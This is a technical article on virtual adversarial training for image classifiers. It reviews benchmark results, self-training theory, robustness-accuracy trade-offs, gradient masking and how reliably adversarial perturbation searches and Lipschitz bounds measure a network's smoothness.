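VAT had a lower error than the network without a penalty in every row. VAT and adversarial training, the two methods that search for a worst direction, clearly beat the other three. The differences between them were small, and adversarial training did slightly better in one row. The type of unit mattered at least as much as the penalty. On the circles, a network of rectified linear units with no penalty had an error of 4.6%, while a network of sigmoid units with VAT had an error of 11.4%. These results are evidence that VAT improves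 a given network, but we can't tell from them whether the cost would correctly rank networks of different types.

### Benchmarks

VAT also lowered test error on real images. The table shows Miyato and colleagues' 2017 results from their own implementations, as percentage test errors. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers. In rows with fewer labels than the full training set, the networks also learned from the remaining images without their labels.

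| Task | No penalty | Random perturbation | Adversarial | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 labels | 1.11 | 0.84 | 0.79 (L∞), 0.71 (L2) | 0.64 |
| MNIST, 1,000 labels | – | 1.58 | – | 1.27 |
| MNIST, 100 labels | – | 6.81 | – | 1.36 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 labels | 6.67 | 6.30 | – | 5.81 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | – | 18.56 | – | 14.87 |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels | – | 8.41 | – | 6.83 |

On MNIST with all labels, the penalty removed a little over 40% of the mistakes. It made only about seven fewer mistakes on the 10,000 test images than adversarial training with the L2 norm, and the standard deviations between runs were three to five images. On CIFAR-10 with all labels, VAT made 86 fewer mistakes than the baseline, which already used dropout.

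The gains are largest when labels are scarce, as the cluster assumption would predict. In the published version of the earlier paper, where Miyato and colleagues used a network with fewer layers, VAT lowered the MNIST error from 4.32% to 1.25% with 3,000 labels and from 21.98% to 2.33% with 100. However, the plain networks learned only from the labelled images, while VAT also used the unlabelled ones, so some of the improvement may come from the extra images. Miyato and colleagues also chose the radius using a validation set of 1,000 images, so the 100-label result required more than 100 labels. The comparison with random perturbation training is better controlled, since both methods use the same unlabelled images.

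A network can keep its cost low by making uncertain predictions for every input. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, Miyato and colleagues also tried a penalty that discourages this, adding the entropy of the output distribution to the loss. Entropy is highest when all labels are equally probable, so the penalty favours confident predictions. A network that is both confident and smooth at every training input has to put its boundaries away from those inputs, ideally in the sparse regions between clusters. With a larger network, the entropy penalty lowered the error of VAT from 14.18% to 13.15% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, and from 5.77% to 4.28% on SVHN with 1,000. Miyato and colleagues also found that too large a radius smooths too much and raises the error, so the radius has to suit the data.

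All these experiments changed the training method and then measured the test error. They show that training with the penalty helped, but not that the cost predicts accuracy. Weight decay also often lowers test error, yet the sum of squared weights is a poor score for comparing networks, because one can change it without changing any output. Showing that the virtual adversarial cost works as a score would require the costs and test errors of many networks, including networks that never trained on the penalty. The best MNIST result that Miyato and colleagues list is from such a network, the ladder network of Rasmus and colleagues, with an error of 0.57% against 0.64% for VAT.

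### Why the worst direction works better than a random one

VAT and random perturbation training differ only in the direction of the perturbation, so comparing their results gives the best evidence that the worst direction matters. Miyato and colleagues consider two explanations for the advantage of VAT. The first is that a random perturbation points in a new direction at every update, so the gradient of the penalty varies a lot between updates and learning may be less stable. A perturbation from power iteration varies less because it always turns towards the most sensitive direction. The second explanation is that smoothing the most sensitive direction improves accuracy more than smoothing all directions equally.

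To separate the two, they measured how much the gradient of the penalty varied relative to its average size. On MNIST, this variation was up to three times as large for random perturbations as for VAT. Averaging over nine independent samples divides the standard deviation by three, so they trained with nine random perturbations per update and averaged the gradients. They also tuned the weight α to 7 for this method and left it at 1 for VAT. At the start of training, the gradients were then no noisier than VAT's. Random perturbation training still performed worse, and its network was less robust to virtual adversarial perturbations, so lower noise can't be the whole explanation.

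The test may have understated how well random perturbation training can do, though, because both methods used a radius of 2. That was the best value for VAT, but the earlier search for random perturbations on MNIST had covered radii from 5 to 15. The larger weight partly compensates, since for small perturbations α = 7 has the same effect as multiplying the radius by √7, to about 5.3. A fairer test would also have tuned the radius for the nine-sample version. Even at its own best radius, however, random perturbation training with one sample had an error of 0.84%, against 0.64% for VAT, so it would have needed a large improvement to match VAT.

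### A theorem about consistent classifiers

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* that smoothness leads to accuracy under certain conditions. They study self-training, in which one classifier labels the unlabelled data and a second classifier learns from these "pseudo-labels". They measure smoothness by the inconsistency R, the share of inputs whose predicted label changes somewhere within a small distance r of the input.

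The theorem needs two assumptions about the data. In the simplest case, two inputs are neighbours if they lie within 2r of each other, which means some point is within r of both.

- Expansion: for any part of a class that makes up at most half of it, the part and its neighbours together contain at least c times as much of the class, where c is greater than 1 (or the whole class, if that is less).
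- Separation: at most a small share μ of inputs lie within r of a point whose true label is different.

The argument is simplest when R is zero. Suppose the classifier labels some of the dog pictures "cat", and that these are at most half of all dog pictures. Because R is zero, neighbours always get the same label, so every dog picture that neighbours one of these is also labelled "cat". By expansion, these pictures and their neighbours make up more of the class than these pictures alone. That is a contradiction, because we started with all the dog pictures labelled "cat". So no label can cover just half of a class or less, which means that all the pictures in a class must have the same label.

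A classifier that labels every picture "cat" also has an R of zero. Wei and colleagues exclude it by requiring the classifier to use every label often enough. With this constraint, the classifier with the lowest inconsistency recovers the true classes but not their names, which can't be determined without labels. Once the names are matched to the classes, its error is at most the larger of 2μ and cμ/(c − 1), which is 0.3% for c = 1.5 and μ = 0.1%.

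A second result uses pseudo-labels and is closer to the question of whether smoothness can serve as a score. Let e be the error of the pseudo-labels and Δ the share of inputs on which a classifier disagrees with them. The error of any classifier then satisfies

$$\text{error} \le \frac{c+1}{c-1}\,\Delta + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,R - e$$

This requires stronger expansion, with c above 3, but only for parts of a class no larger than the share that the pseudo-labels get wrong, which must be below one third in every class. If the pseudo-labels are wrong for 10% of each class, c = 6, and the classifier disagrees with 10% of the pseudo-labels, its error is at most 4% + 2.4R, where R is its inconsistency. An inconsistency of 1% gives a limit of 6.4%, which is below the pseudo-labels' 10% error, while an inconsistency of 5% gives a limit of 16%.

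Under these assumptions, if two classifiers fit the pseudo-labels equally well, the more consistent one has the better guarantee, though not necessarily the lower error, because the formula gives only an upper limit. R counts changes of label, whereas the virtual adversarial cost measures changes in probability. R also refers to the whole population of possible inputs. Wei and colleagues do not expect expansion to hold within a training set, because its examples are too far apart to be neighbours, and they need a separate bound to get from the training set to the population.

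The expansion assumption is hard to check on real images because it concerns images that nobody has collected. Wei and colleagues instead used images from a generative model, so that they could search for neighbours among all the images the model could produce. Their classifier mislabelled about 6% of the images, and about 20% of the images they tested had a mislabelled neighbour that looked very similar. The neighbourhood of the mislabelled images was therefore about three times as large as the mislabelled set. This supports expansion for one set of images, but the theorem requires it for every sufficiently small part of a class. Self-training with VAT then raised the accuracy from 93.74% to 95.69%. It was also more likely to correct a mislabelled image that was close to a correctly labelled one, as the theory would suggest.

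Other guarantees for self-training also depend on a reasonable starting point. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes one result in which a method can get arbitrarily close to the best possible error with enough unlabelled data, if the error of the first pseudo-labels is below a fixed constant.

### Current uses and ablations

Much of the later work with the penalty is in domain adaptation, where a classifier has labels for one kind of data (the source) and must work on another kind without labels (the target). An ablation adds or removes one component at a time, so it can show how much the penalty contributes. Wei and colleagues ran one on six pairs of data sets. The figures are percentage accuracies on the target data. The last column combines VAT with an entropy penalty and perturbations of the hidden layers, but uses no pseudo-labels.

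| Source and target | Source labels only | Pseudo-labels | Pseudo-labels and VAT | VAT and entropy, no pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to SVHN | 35.8 | 38.3 | 41.7 | 20.6 |
| MNIST to MNIST-M (digits on coloured backgrounds) | 57.3 | 60.7 | 79.8 | 28.9 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 85.4 | 92.3 | 97.6 | 83.2 |
| Synthetic digits to SVHN | 86.3 | 90.6 | 93.4 | 83.6 |
| Synthetic to real traffic signs | 77.8 | 85.7 | 90.5 | 42.8 |
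| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 (both photographs of objects) | 58.7 | 62.0 | 62.3 | 67.6 |

Adding VAT to pseudo-labels raised accuracy on all six pairs, by between 0.3 and 19.1 percentage points. These are single runs, and each accuracy is the best reached during training, so the smallest gain could easily be chance. Without pseudo-labels, VAT and the entropy penalty did worse than training on the source labels alone for five of the six pairs, sometimes by a very large margin. This is probably because the two penalties make the network smooth and confident around whatever labels it already gives the target images. If most of a cluster starts out with the wrong label, the penalties can spread that label to the rest.

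Researchers still use the penalty in 2026. *CPDA* (Ott and Mutschler, 2026) adapts classifiers of time series, such as motion-sensor recordings, from one user or device to another. The method matches the source and target data class by class, using the classifier's own predictions as soft pseudo-labels for the target. It includes VAT, with a default weight of 0.1, to make those predictions more stable. The method had the highest accuracy in five of the nine combinations of data set and network that Ott and Mutschler present as representative.

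We can learn little from these results about how much VAT contributed. Ott and Mutschler tried weights of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25 for the penalty, but not zero. One of the strongest methods they compared against, DIRT-T (2018), also includes VAT. On one activity-recognition task, DIRT-T reached 80.1% and the new method reached 81.8%, but because both use the penalty, the difference can't show what the penalty does.

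Rangwani (2024), in *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data*, uses virtual adversarial perturbations in domain adaptation to help choose which few target images a person should label. The choice depends on a virtual adversarial score and on two other scores, for how diverse and how representative the selected images are. The virtual adversarial score compares images under one network, so it can be useful even if the average cost is a poor way to compare networks.

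## The case that smoothness and accuracy must be measured separately

A classifier can reach the lowest possible virtual adversarial cost by ignoring its input. If it assigns every digit image a 0.99 probability of being a "7", no perturbation changes its output, so its cost is zero at every radius and in every norm. On a test set with equal numbers of the ten digits, its error is 90%, no better than guessing. An untrained network similarly has a cost near zero and an error of about 90%.

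The same problem arises with classifiers that do respond to their inputs. If a network labels 99% of digits correctly and we rename its outputs so that 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2, and so on, with 9 becoming 0, its accuracy falls to at most 1%. The cost stays the same at every input, because the KL divergence adds up the same terms in a different order. The cost doesn't depend on the true label, so it can't distinguish a smooth function that is right from one that is wrong.

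The cost can also change while every predicted label stays the same. In the earlier example with two labels, the logit was 1 and the cost at a radius of 0.1 was 0.0263. Halving all the scores before the softmax halves the logit everywhere without changing its sign. Training, test and adversarial error therefore stay the same, but the cost falls to 0.0075.

### When the most accurate classifier is not the most stable

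These classifiers are contrived, but *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that for some data no classifier can be both smooth and accurate.

Each input has one of two equally common labels, +1 or −1. The first feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the other features is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean η times the label, where η is small. With 10,000 of these weak features and η = 0.03, each has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But their average has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

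A perturbation of up to 0.06 in the L∞ norm can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. This reverses the sign of the mean of their average, so a classifier that relies on the average is right only 0.13% of the time. The first feature is always 1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the perturbation.

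No other classifier can avoid the conflict, because the perturbed weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. Suppose the true label and the first feature are both +1. After the perturbation, the input looks like an ordinary input with the label −1 and a wrong first feature. The classifier has to treat the two alike, so it can be right about only one of them. Ordinary inputs with a wrong first feature make up 5% of the data, while perturbed inputs with a correct one make up 95%, or 19 times as many. A classifier with a test error of δ therefore has an accuracy of at most 19δ on perturbed inputs. If it is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs, it is at most 19% accurate on perturbed ones. More training data can't help, because the conflict is in the distribution of the data.

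The virtual adversarial cost uses the L2 norm, so the example needs one change. The perturbation has an L2 length of 6 (0.06 times the square root of 10,000), which is more than enough to flip a first feature of 1 or −1, but it can't flip one of 10 or −10, so we use those values instead. Suppose also that each classifier gives a probability of 0.99 to the label it chooses. At a radius of 6, the classifier that uses the first feature has a cost of zero and a test error of 5%. The classifier that uses the average has a test error of 0.13%, but its cost is about 4.5 at almost every input, which is the KL divergence when the perturbation swaps the probabilities of the two labels.

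Tsipras and colleagues found a similar conflict on real images when they trained networks on adversarially perturbed inputs. The table shows their percentage errors on CIFAR-10 for the L2 norm. The adversarial errors are for perturbations of the same radius as in training.

| Training radius | Test error | Adversarial error | Adversarial error without adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.80 | – | – |
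| 0.08 | 8.23 | 15.30 | 54.40 |
| 0.31 | 11.62 | 31.31 | 91.20 |
| 1.25 | 24.25 | 60.24 | 96.70 |

On MNIST, a radius of 0.5 lowered the test error from 0.69% to 0.59%, but a radius of 2.5 raised it to 2.21%. Adversarial training helped when there were few training examples, especially on MNIST, and hurt when there were many. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that with little data it works like extra training examples, while with plenty of data it mainly stops the network from using features that are predictive but easy to disturb. This would also fit the results for VAT, which gained most when labels were scarce.

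### TRADES

Adversarial training uses the true labels, so it provides only indirect evidence about a penalty that doesn't. TRADES, introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), is closer to VAT. It divides the adversarial error into the ordinary test error and the boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for some perturbation within the radius to cause a mistake. If a classifier mislabels 5% of images and such a perturbation could make it mislabel another 30%, its adversarial error is 35%.

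Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict between test error and boundary error with inputs that are numbers from 0 to 1, where the correct label alternates between stripes of width ε. A classifier that reproduces the stripes has no test error, but every input lies within ε of a boundary, so its adversarial error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label has a test error of 50% and no boundary error, so its adversarial error is only 50%. Stripes this narrow violate the smoothness assumption completely, and real images presumably violate it much less.

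To reduce the boundary error, TRADES adds a penalty for the largest difference between the network's outputs at an input and at a perturbed copy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes this as the maximum KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which makes it nearly the same as the virtual adversarial cost. Like that cost, the penalty doesn't depend on the label, so TRADES can also use unlabelled data.

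TRADES uses a stronger search for the perturbation than VAT does. Both start from a tiny random perturbation. On CIFAR-10, TRADES then takes ten steps, each of which shifts every pixel value by 0.007 in whichever direction increases the divergence, while keeping each pixel's total shift within 0.031. Each step uses the gradient at the current perturbed image. VAT's power iteration uses only gradients very close to the original input, so it can't account for how the divergence changes further out.

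Zhang and colleagues trained the same type of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with different weights for the penalty. The errors are percentages.

| Weight of the penalty | Test error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.69 | 73.47 |
| 0.4 | 12.09 | 58.50 |
| 1 | 12.99 | 55.32 |
| 2 | 14.78 | 51.78 |
| 5 | 18.28 | 49.36 |

The adversarial error fell by a third, but the test error more than doubled. A heavier weight should also have made the penalty smaller, so the smoother networks probably had higher test error. On MNIST, the same range of weights raised the test error only from 0.59% to 0.84%, perhaps because the task is easier.

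Low test error didn't require robustness either. With a larger network, ordinary training gave a test error of 4.71% on CIFAR-10, and TRADES with a weight of 6 gave 15.08%. Zhang and colleagues also tried an older method that perturbs inputs with random noise, which gave a test error of 5.36% but an adversarial error of 99.85%.

### Whether the trade-off persists

Training methods have improved since then, but most robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 adversarially trained networks, published between 2018 and 2024, from the public leaderboard RobustBench. Where accuracy figures existed for an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture, the average drop in accuracy ranged from 4.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with L2 perturbations to 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes. Only two networks were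 more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points, and one of those counterparts had a different architecture.

The loss in accuracy has shrunk over time. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the average robust network was 25 points less accurate than the best ordinary network in 2019 and about 14 points less in 2024. Bunzel reports accuracy and robustness separately, arguing that combining them would hide information.

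Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust Alignment* that one of these numbers can change without the other. They identified CIFAR-10 training images so close to the decision boundary that a tenth of the usual perturbation causes a mistake. Using weaker perturbations for these images during adversarial training could raise accuracy on unperturbed images while leaving robustness almost the same. Weakening the perturbations for all the other images greatly reduced robustness.

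It is less clear whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) called the question open, and *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that accuracy and robustness can coexist. The most precise recent evidence that they can coexist comes from *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026). For two classes and a classifier that can take any shape, it compares the decision boundaries of the most robust and most accurate classifiers. Under certain conditions on the data, the distance between these boundaries is at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth. This supports Nakkiran's earlier suggestion that robustness conflicts with simple classifiers more than with accuracy.

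The theorem guarantees that the conflict fades as the radius shrinks, but it may still be large at any particular radius. In the example from Tsipras and colleagues, a shift of only 0.06 equals the whole distance between the two classes' means in each weak feature. Limits on the type of classifier also matter. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for a simplified transformer, adversarial training causes a fixed loss of ordinary accuracy even with unlimited data, except in one special case.

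### Smoothing too far

When the radius ε is large, a low cost can be a sign of mistakes. Suppose there are two labels, and two images with different correct labels lie within ε of each other. A classifier that gives each image's correct label a probability of 0.99 has a cost of at least 4.5 at each image. A classifier with a cost near zero at these images would have to give them nearly the same output, so it would be wrong about one of them or unsure about both.

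Miyato and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained networks with different radii on SVHN and CIFAR-10 and looked at the perturbed images. At small radii, people can hardly tell these images from the originals. On CIFAR-10, the radius with the best validation results already gave images "on the verge of total corruption". They attribute the higher errors at larger radii to VAT smoothing the output over "unnatural" images that the network would never need to classify.

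Miyato and colleagues also measured how often perturbations changed the predictions of two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with VAT and one without. While the images were still recognisable, perturbations changed the VAT network's predictions much less often. Much larger perturbations changed them more often. Miyato and colleagues consider this an advantage, because keeping the original label for a ruined image is unnecessary and may be harmful.

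*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) studies this fault directly by altering images so that the correct label changes but the network's answer doesn't. Networks trained to resist perturbations within a fixed radius were more vulnerable to such changes than ordinary networks. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) adds that this vulnerability is unavoidable at large radii if the norm doesn't match human perception. The L2 norm matches it poorly because a few pen strokes that turn one digit into another can be a smaller change under that norm than a slight shift in every pixel's brightness.

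### When the score is also the training target

VAT minimises the virtual adversarial cost, so a low cost after training shows that the optimisation worked. It isn't independent evidence that the network will generalise, because the cost would be just as low if the smoothing hadn't improved accuracy. Training error has the same weakness, since a large network can bring it to zero without learning anything useful about new data.

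Lowering the virtual adversarial cost far enough leads back to the constant classifier, which gives every input the same label. In Zhang and colleagues' example with stripes, the best solution under TRADES approaches this classifier as the penalty's weight increases. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues give a related warning about over-optimising "a possibly wrong robustness objective".

Miyato and colleagues chose the radius based on validation results, so their published VAT networks exclude the settings that smoothed too much. A reader who sees only these networks could easily overestimate how closely virtual adversarial cost and accuracy are related.

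### What remains in dispute

Those who see a low virtual adversarial cost as a good sign can accept most of these points. Stated carefully, their claim applies only to networks that fit the same training data equally well. The constant classifier and the network with renamed outputs don't fit the training data, and the classifier that uses only the first feature gets 5% of its training examples wrong. A heavy TRADES penalty probably raises the training error too, although Zhang and colleagues don't include it in their comparison. Halving the scores is harder to dismiss because it changes no answers, but it does change the training loss, so the networks being compared must have equal training loss as well as equal training error.

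Even then, the ranking can depend on the radius. Suppose each of the two classifiers from the adjusted example memorises its exceptions, giving the correct label within a distance of 0.5 of any training example it would otherwise get wrong. Both now give every training example's correct label a probability of 0.99, so their training errors and losses are identical. Their test errors don't change, because inputs are typically about 140 apart and a new one will practically never fall within 0.5 of a memorised one. The costs in the table are averages over the training inputs.

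| Classifier | Test error | Cost at radius 1 | Cost at radius 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature, with memorised exceptions | 5% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Average of weak features, with memorised exceptions | 0.13% | 0.10 | 4.5 |

At a radius of 1, the more accurate classifier has the lower cost, because it has memorised far fewer exceptions and a small perturbation can undo each one. At a radius of 6, the more accurate classifier's cost is about twenty times the other's, because perturbations can now reverse the weak features. The cost also depends on the choice of inputs. New inputs include no memorised exceptions, so the less accurate classifier has a cost of zero on them at both radii.

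Real networks may not behave like this, and we can only find out by experiment. The experiments need to compare networks that fit the same training data equally well, and test whether a lower virtual adversarial cost goes with a lower test error. The radius must be small enough that the correct label rarely changes within it.

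## Does the computed cost find the largest change?

A computed virtual adversarial cost is only a lower bound on the true maximum, because the search may not find the worst perturbation. A low value can mean that the network is smooth or that the search missed the directions in which it isn't. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem for adversarial error in *Adversarial Frontiers*, where a strong network and a weak search can both produce a low error.

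### Confidence and distance to the boundary

The two-label classifier in the earlier worked example has a logit of 1 and weights of length 5, so its input is 0.2 from the boundary between the labels. Multiplying the weights and the constant by 4 or by 20 does not move the boundary, so any given input gets the same label from all three classifiers. At a radius of 0.1, no perturbation of this input can reach the boundary. The costs below are for the worst perturbation, which is towards the boundary, and the estimates are ½ε²λ₁.

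| Length of weights | Probability of first label | Cost, ε = 0.1 | Estimate, ε = 0.1 | Cost, ε = 0.3 | Estimate, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.731 | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.982 | 0.073 | 0.035 | 2.0 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.999999998 | 0.000045 | 0.0000001 | 10 | 0.0000009 |

At a radius of 0.1, the cost nearly triples from the first row to the second, then falls to less than a thousandth of that value. In 2016, Miyato and colleagues approximated the cost for this kind of model as ½p(1 − p)ε²‖w‖², where p is the probability of the first label and ‖w‖ is the length of the weights. Lengthening the weights increases ‖w‖² but also pushes p towards 1, which makes p(1 − p) shrink exponentially. The true cost peaks at a length of about 15. Below that length, a low cost means that the output changes slowly everywhere, but far above it, a low cost means that the output is saturated,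 so it is flat around the input and changes abruptly near the boundary.

The cost therefore depends on both the network's confidence and the input's distance from the decision boundary. Multiplying all the scores by a constant is the same as changing the temperature, which divides the scores before the softmax. Training tends to enlarge the scores, because a network that already labels every training example correctly can still lower its training loss that way. Two networks with the same decision boundary could then have very different costs just because one trained for longer.

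### Where the quadratic approximation fails

At a radius of 0.3, a perturbation can cross the boundary. The classifier with weights of length 100 then moves nearly all its probability from one label to the other, and the true cost is about 10. The quadratic estimate is about ten million times too small, because it extrapolates from the curvature at the input, where the output is almost flat. How small ε must be for the approximation to hold therefore depends on the network's confidence.

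In a linear model, power iteration still finds the right direction but may get the sign wrong, which can lower the result by far more than the 14% in the earlier example. With weights of length 100 and a radius of 0.3, the perturbation towards the boundary gives a divergence of 10, and the opposite one gives 0.00000006.

In a nonlinear network, power iteration can also find the wrong direction. Suppose the logit is 1 − x₁ − 40 max(0, x₂ − 0.05) and the input is (0, 0). Very close to the input, only x₁ affects the output, so at a radius of 0.1 power iteration returns (0.1, 0) or (−0.1, 0), however many iterations it runs. Either perturbation gives a divergence of about 0.001. The perturbation (0, 0.1) lowers the logit to −1 and gives a divergence of 0.46.

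Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, calls the direction from power iteration a "crude and cheap approximation". It is exact only if the output changes in proportion to the size of the perturbation, which it rarely does. Terjék measured the gradient at a distance of ξ = 10 from the input, whereas Miyato and colleagues used ξ = 0.000001. Terjék saw no significant effect from changing ξ, but it would matter in the example above, where a third of random starts would land on the steep part and find the right direction if ξ were 0.1.

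### Rounding errors

A tiny ξ can also make the computed gradient zero, because computers store numbers with limited precision. For the linear classifier, the gradient of the divergence is the weight vector times q − p, where p and q are the probabilities of the first label at the input and at the point a distance ξ away. With weights of length 100 and ξ = 0.000001, the logit changes by at most 0.0001, and the probability by at most 0.0000000000002. Neural networks often use 32-bit numbers, which are about 0.00000006 apart just below 1. Both probabilities therefore round to exactly 1, and the computed gradient is zero. The algorithm then divides by the gradient's length, which is also zero. Code that avoids this by adding a small constant to the length would return a perturbation of zero, and the computed cost would be zero, the best possible value.

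A softmax that stores both probabilities separately delays the failure, because 32-bit numbers are much closer together near zero. The second label's probability rounds to zero only at a logit of about 104. Rounding in the logit itself matters sooner. Near a logit of 20, 32-bit numbers are about 0.000002 apart, and for an image of 784 pixels a random start typically changes the logit by only 0.0000036. Miyato and colleagues mention differentiating twice as an exact alternative. This removes the need for ξ, but the result still describes only the flat region around the input.

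Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show the effect in a real CIFAR-10 network. They searched for perturbations that cause mistakes by following the gradient of the classification loss, which vanishes for the same reason. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and the search was ineffective. The search worked much better when they divided the scores by a constant before the softmax, which doesn't change any of the network's answers.

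*Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes the opposite problem, in which a network's scores are so close to zero that the loss barely changes from one step to the next. A standard search overestimated robust accuracy (the share of inputs that no allowed perturbation can make the network mislabel) by more than 7 percentage points for four of the 19 networks examined, all of which had either very large or very small scores.

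For the virtual adversarial cost, one can fix this by searching for the perturbation with the scores divided by 10 or 100, then computing the divergence with the original scores. The result is still a lower bound on the largest divergence, because any perturbation within the radius gives one, however it was found. In the linear example, dividing the scores by 20 gives back the classifier with weights of length 5, for which one iteration finds the direction.

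### Gradient masking

Saturation is one cause of gradient masking, in which the gradients near an input don't lead a search to the perturbations that change the output. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences against adversarial examples from a single conference and found that seven relied on a form of it. With searches adapted to each defence, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They describe three causes: gradients can be missing or wrong because of rounding or a step with no derivative, they can be random because the network or its preprocessing is random, and they can vanish or explode in very deep computations.

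Masking can be accidental. VAT lowers the divergence at the perturbation that a short search finds, either by making the network smoother or by making the search miss the largest change. A score from the same short search would fall in both cases, so it may favour a VAT network over a ladder network, which never trained against that search. In the CIFAR-10 comparison described earlier, Miyato and colleagues also tested the VAT network on perturbations computed from the other network. In the examples they show, the VAT network still labelled the images correctly as long as the images were recognisable. This is some evidence that it really was smoother, though perturbations computed from another network are a weak test.

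Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- A one-step search does better than a search with many steps.
- A search without gradients does better than one with them.
- Random sampling finds mistakes that the gradient search misses.
- The search doesn't always succeed even when perturbations can be as large as it likes.
- A larger radius doesn't lead to more successes.

Gradients can be unreliable even when none of these signs appear. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample that passes all five tests, although its apparent robustness comes mainly from masked gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) describes another case that was hard to detect without rescaling the scores.

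### Stronger searches

The usual next step after power iteration is projected gradient descent (PGD), which recomputes the gradient after every step. TRADES uses this search. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses a typical setup, running PGD for 20 steps from each of three random starting points and keeping the worst result for each input.

Restarts matter when the output is flat near the input. In the example with the steep region beyond x₂ = 0.05, PGD started close to the input would never reach that region. A random starting point within the radius lands there about one time in five, so ten restarts would find the region with a probability of nearly 90%. In an image of 784 pixels, though, a random starting point almost never lies that far along one particular direction, so restarts alone don't guarantee finding such a region.

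More steps don't guarantee it either. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps and found that it tended to level off below the best value, whatever step size they chose. They developed a version that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. Their AutoAttack combines two forms of this search with two other methods:

- a search with 100 steps that maximises the ordinary classification loss
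- a second search with 100 steps per target, which aims at each of nine wrong labels in turn and uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label and, as *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves, also gives the same result at every scale
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 changes per image

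Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 published networks. For all but two, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

AutoAttack is still the standard in 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the tool behind the RobustBench leaderboard. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) found that AutoAttack reliably beat ordinary PGD with thousands of iterations. Scionis and colleagues object that AutoAttack doesn't show how close its result is to the worst case. Under the L2 norm, their own combination of searches matched or beat AutoAttack for 12 of 13 networks. It used 4,000 forward and backward passes per image, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566.

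These methods look for wrong labels, not for the largest KL divergence. The first method is easy to adapt by replacing its loss with the divergence, as TRADES does. Even without that change, the methods provide a useful check on the computed cost. If a network gives its chosen label a probability of 0.99 and a perturbation changes the label, the probability of the original label must have fallen to 0.5 or less, so the divergence is at least about 0.64. If AutoAttack can change the label for 20% of a set of such images within the radius, the average cost over the set must be at least 0.127. A reported cost of 0.01 would then mean that the search had missed much larger changes.

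### Upper bounds

A stronger search can only raise the lower bound on the largest change. Showing that no perturbation changes the output by more than a given amount requires an upper bound, and most upper bounds use a Lipschitz constant.

Terjék shows that VAT, with the KL divergence replaced by a true distance, is a special case of penalising a network's Lipschitz constant. For small perturbations, the KL divergence is about half the squared distance between the two vectors obtained by replacing each output probability p with 2√p. As the radius ε shrinks, √(2 × cost)/ε therefore approaches √λ₁, the local Lipschitz constant of the function that maps inputs to these vectors.

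At larger radii, a Lipschitz constant for the scores that enter the softmax gives an upper bound. If L is that constant in the L2 norm, the scores can change by at most Lε. The matrix of second derivatives of the divergence with respect to the scores never has an eigenvalue above ½, so

$$\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \varepsilon} D(r) \le \tfrac{1}{4} L^2 \varepsilon^2$$

At a radius of 0.1, the bound is 0.031, 0.5 and 12.5 for the three linear classifiers, while the true costs are 0.026, 0.073 and 0.000045. Saturation can't make the bound misleadingly low, but it can make the bound very loose. With two labels, computing the divergence at the lowest and highest values the logit could reach gives a tighter bound. For a linear classifier, this tighter bound equals the true cost.

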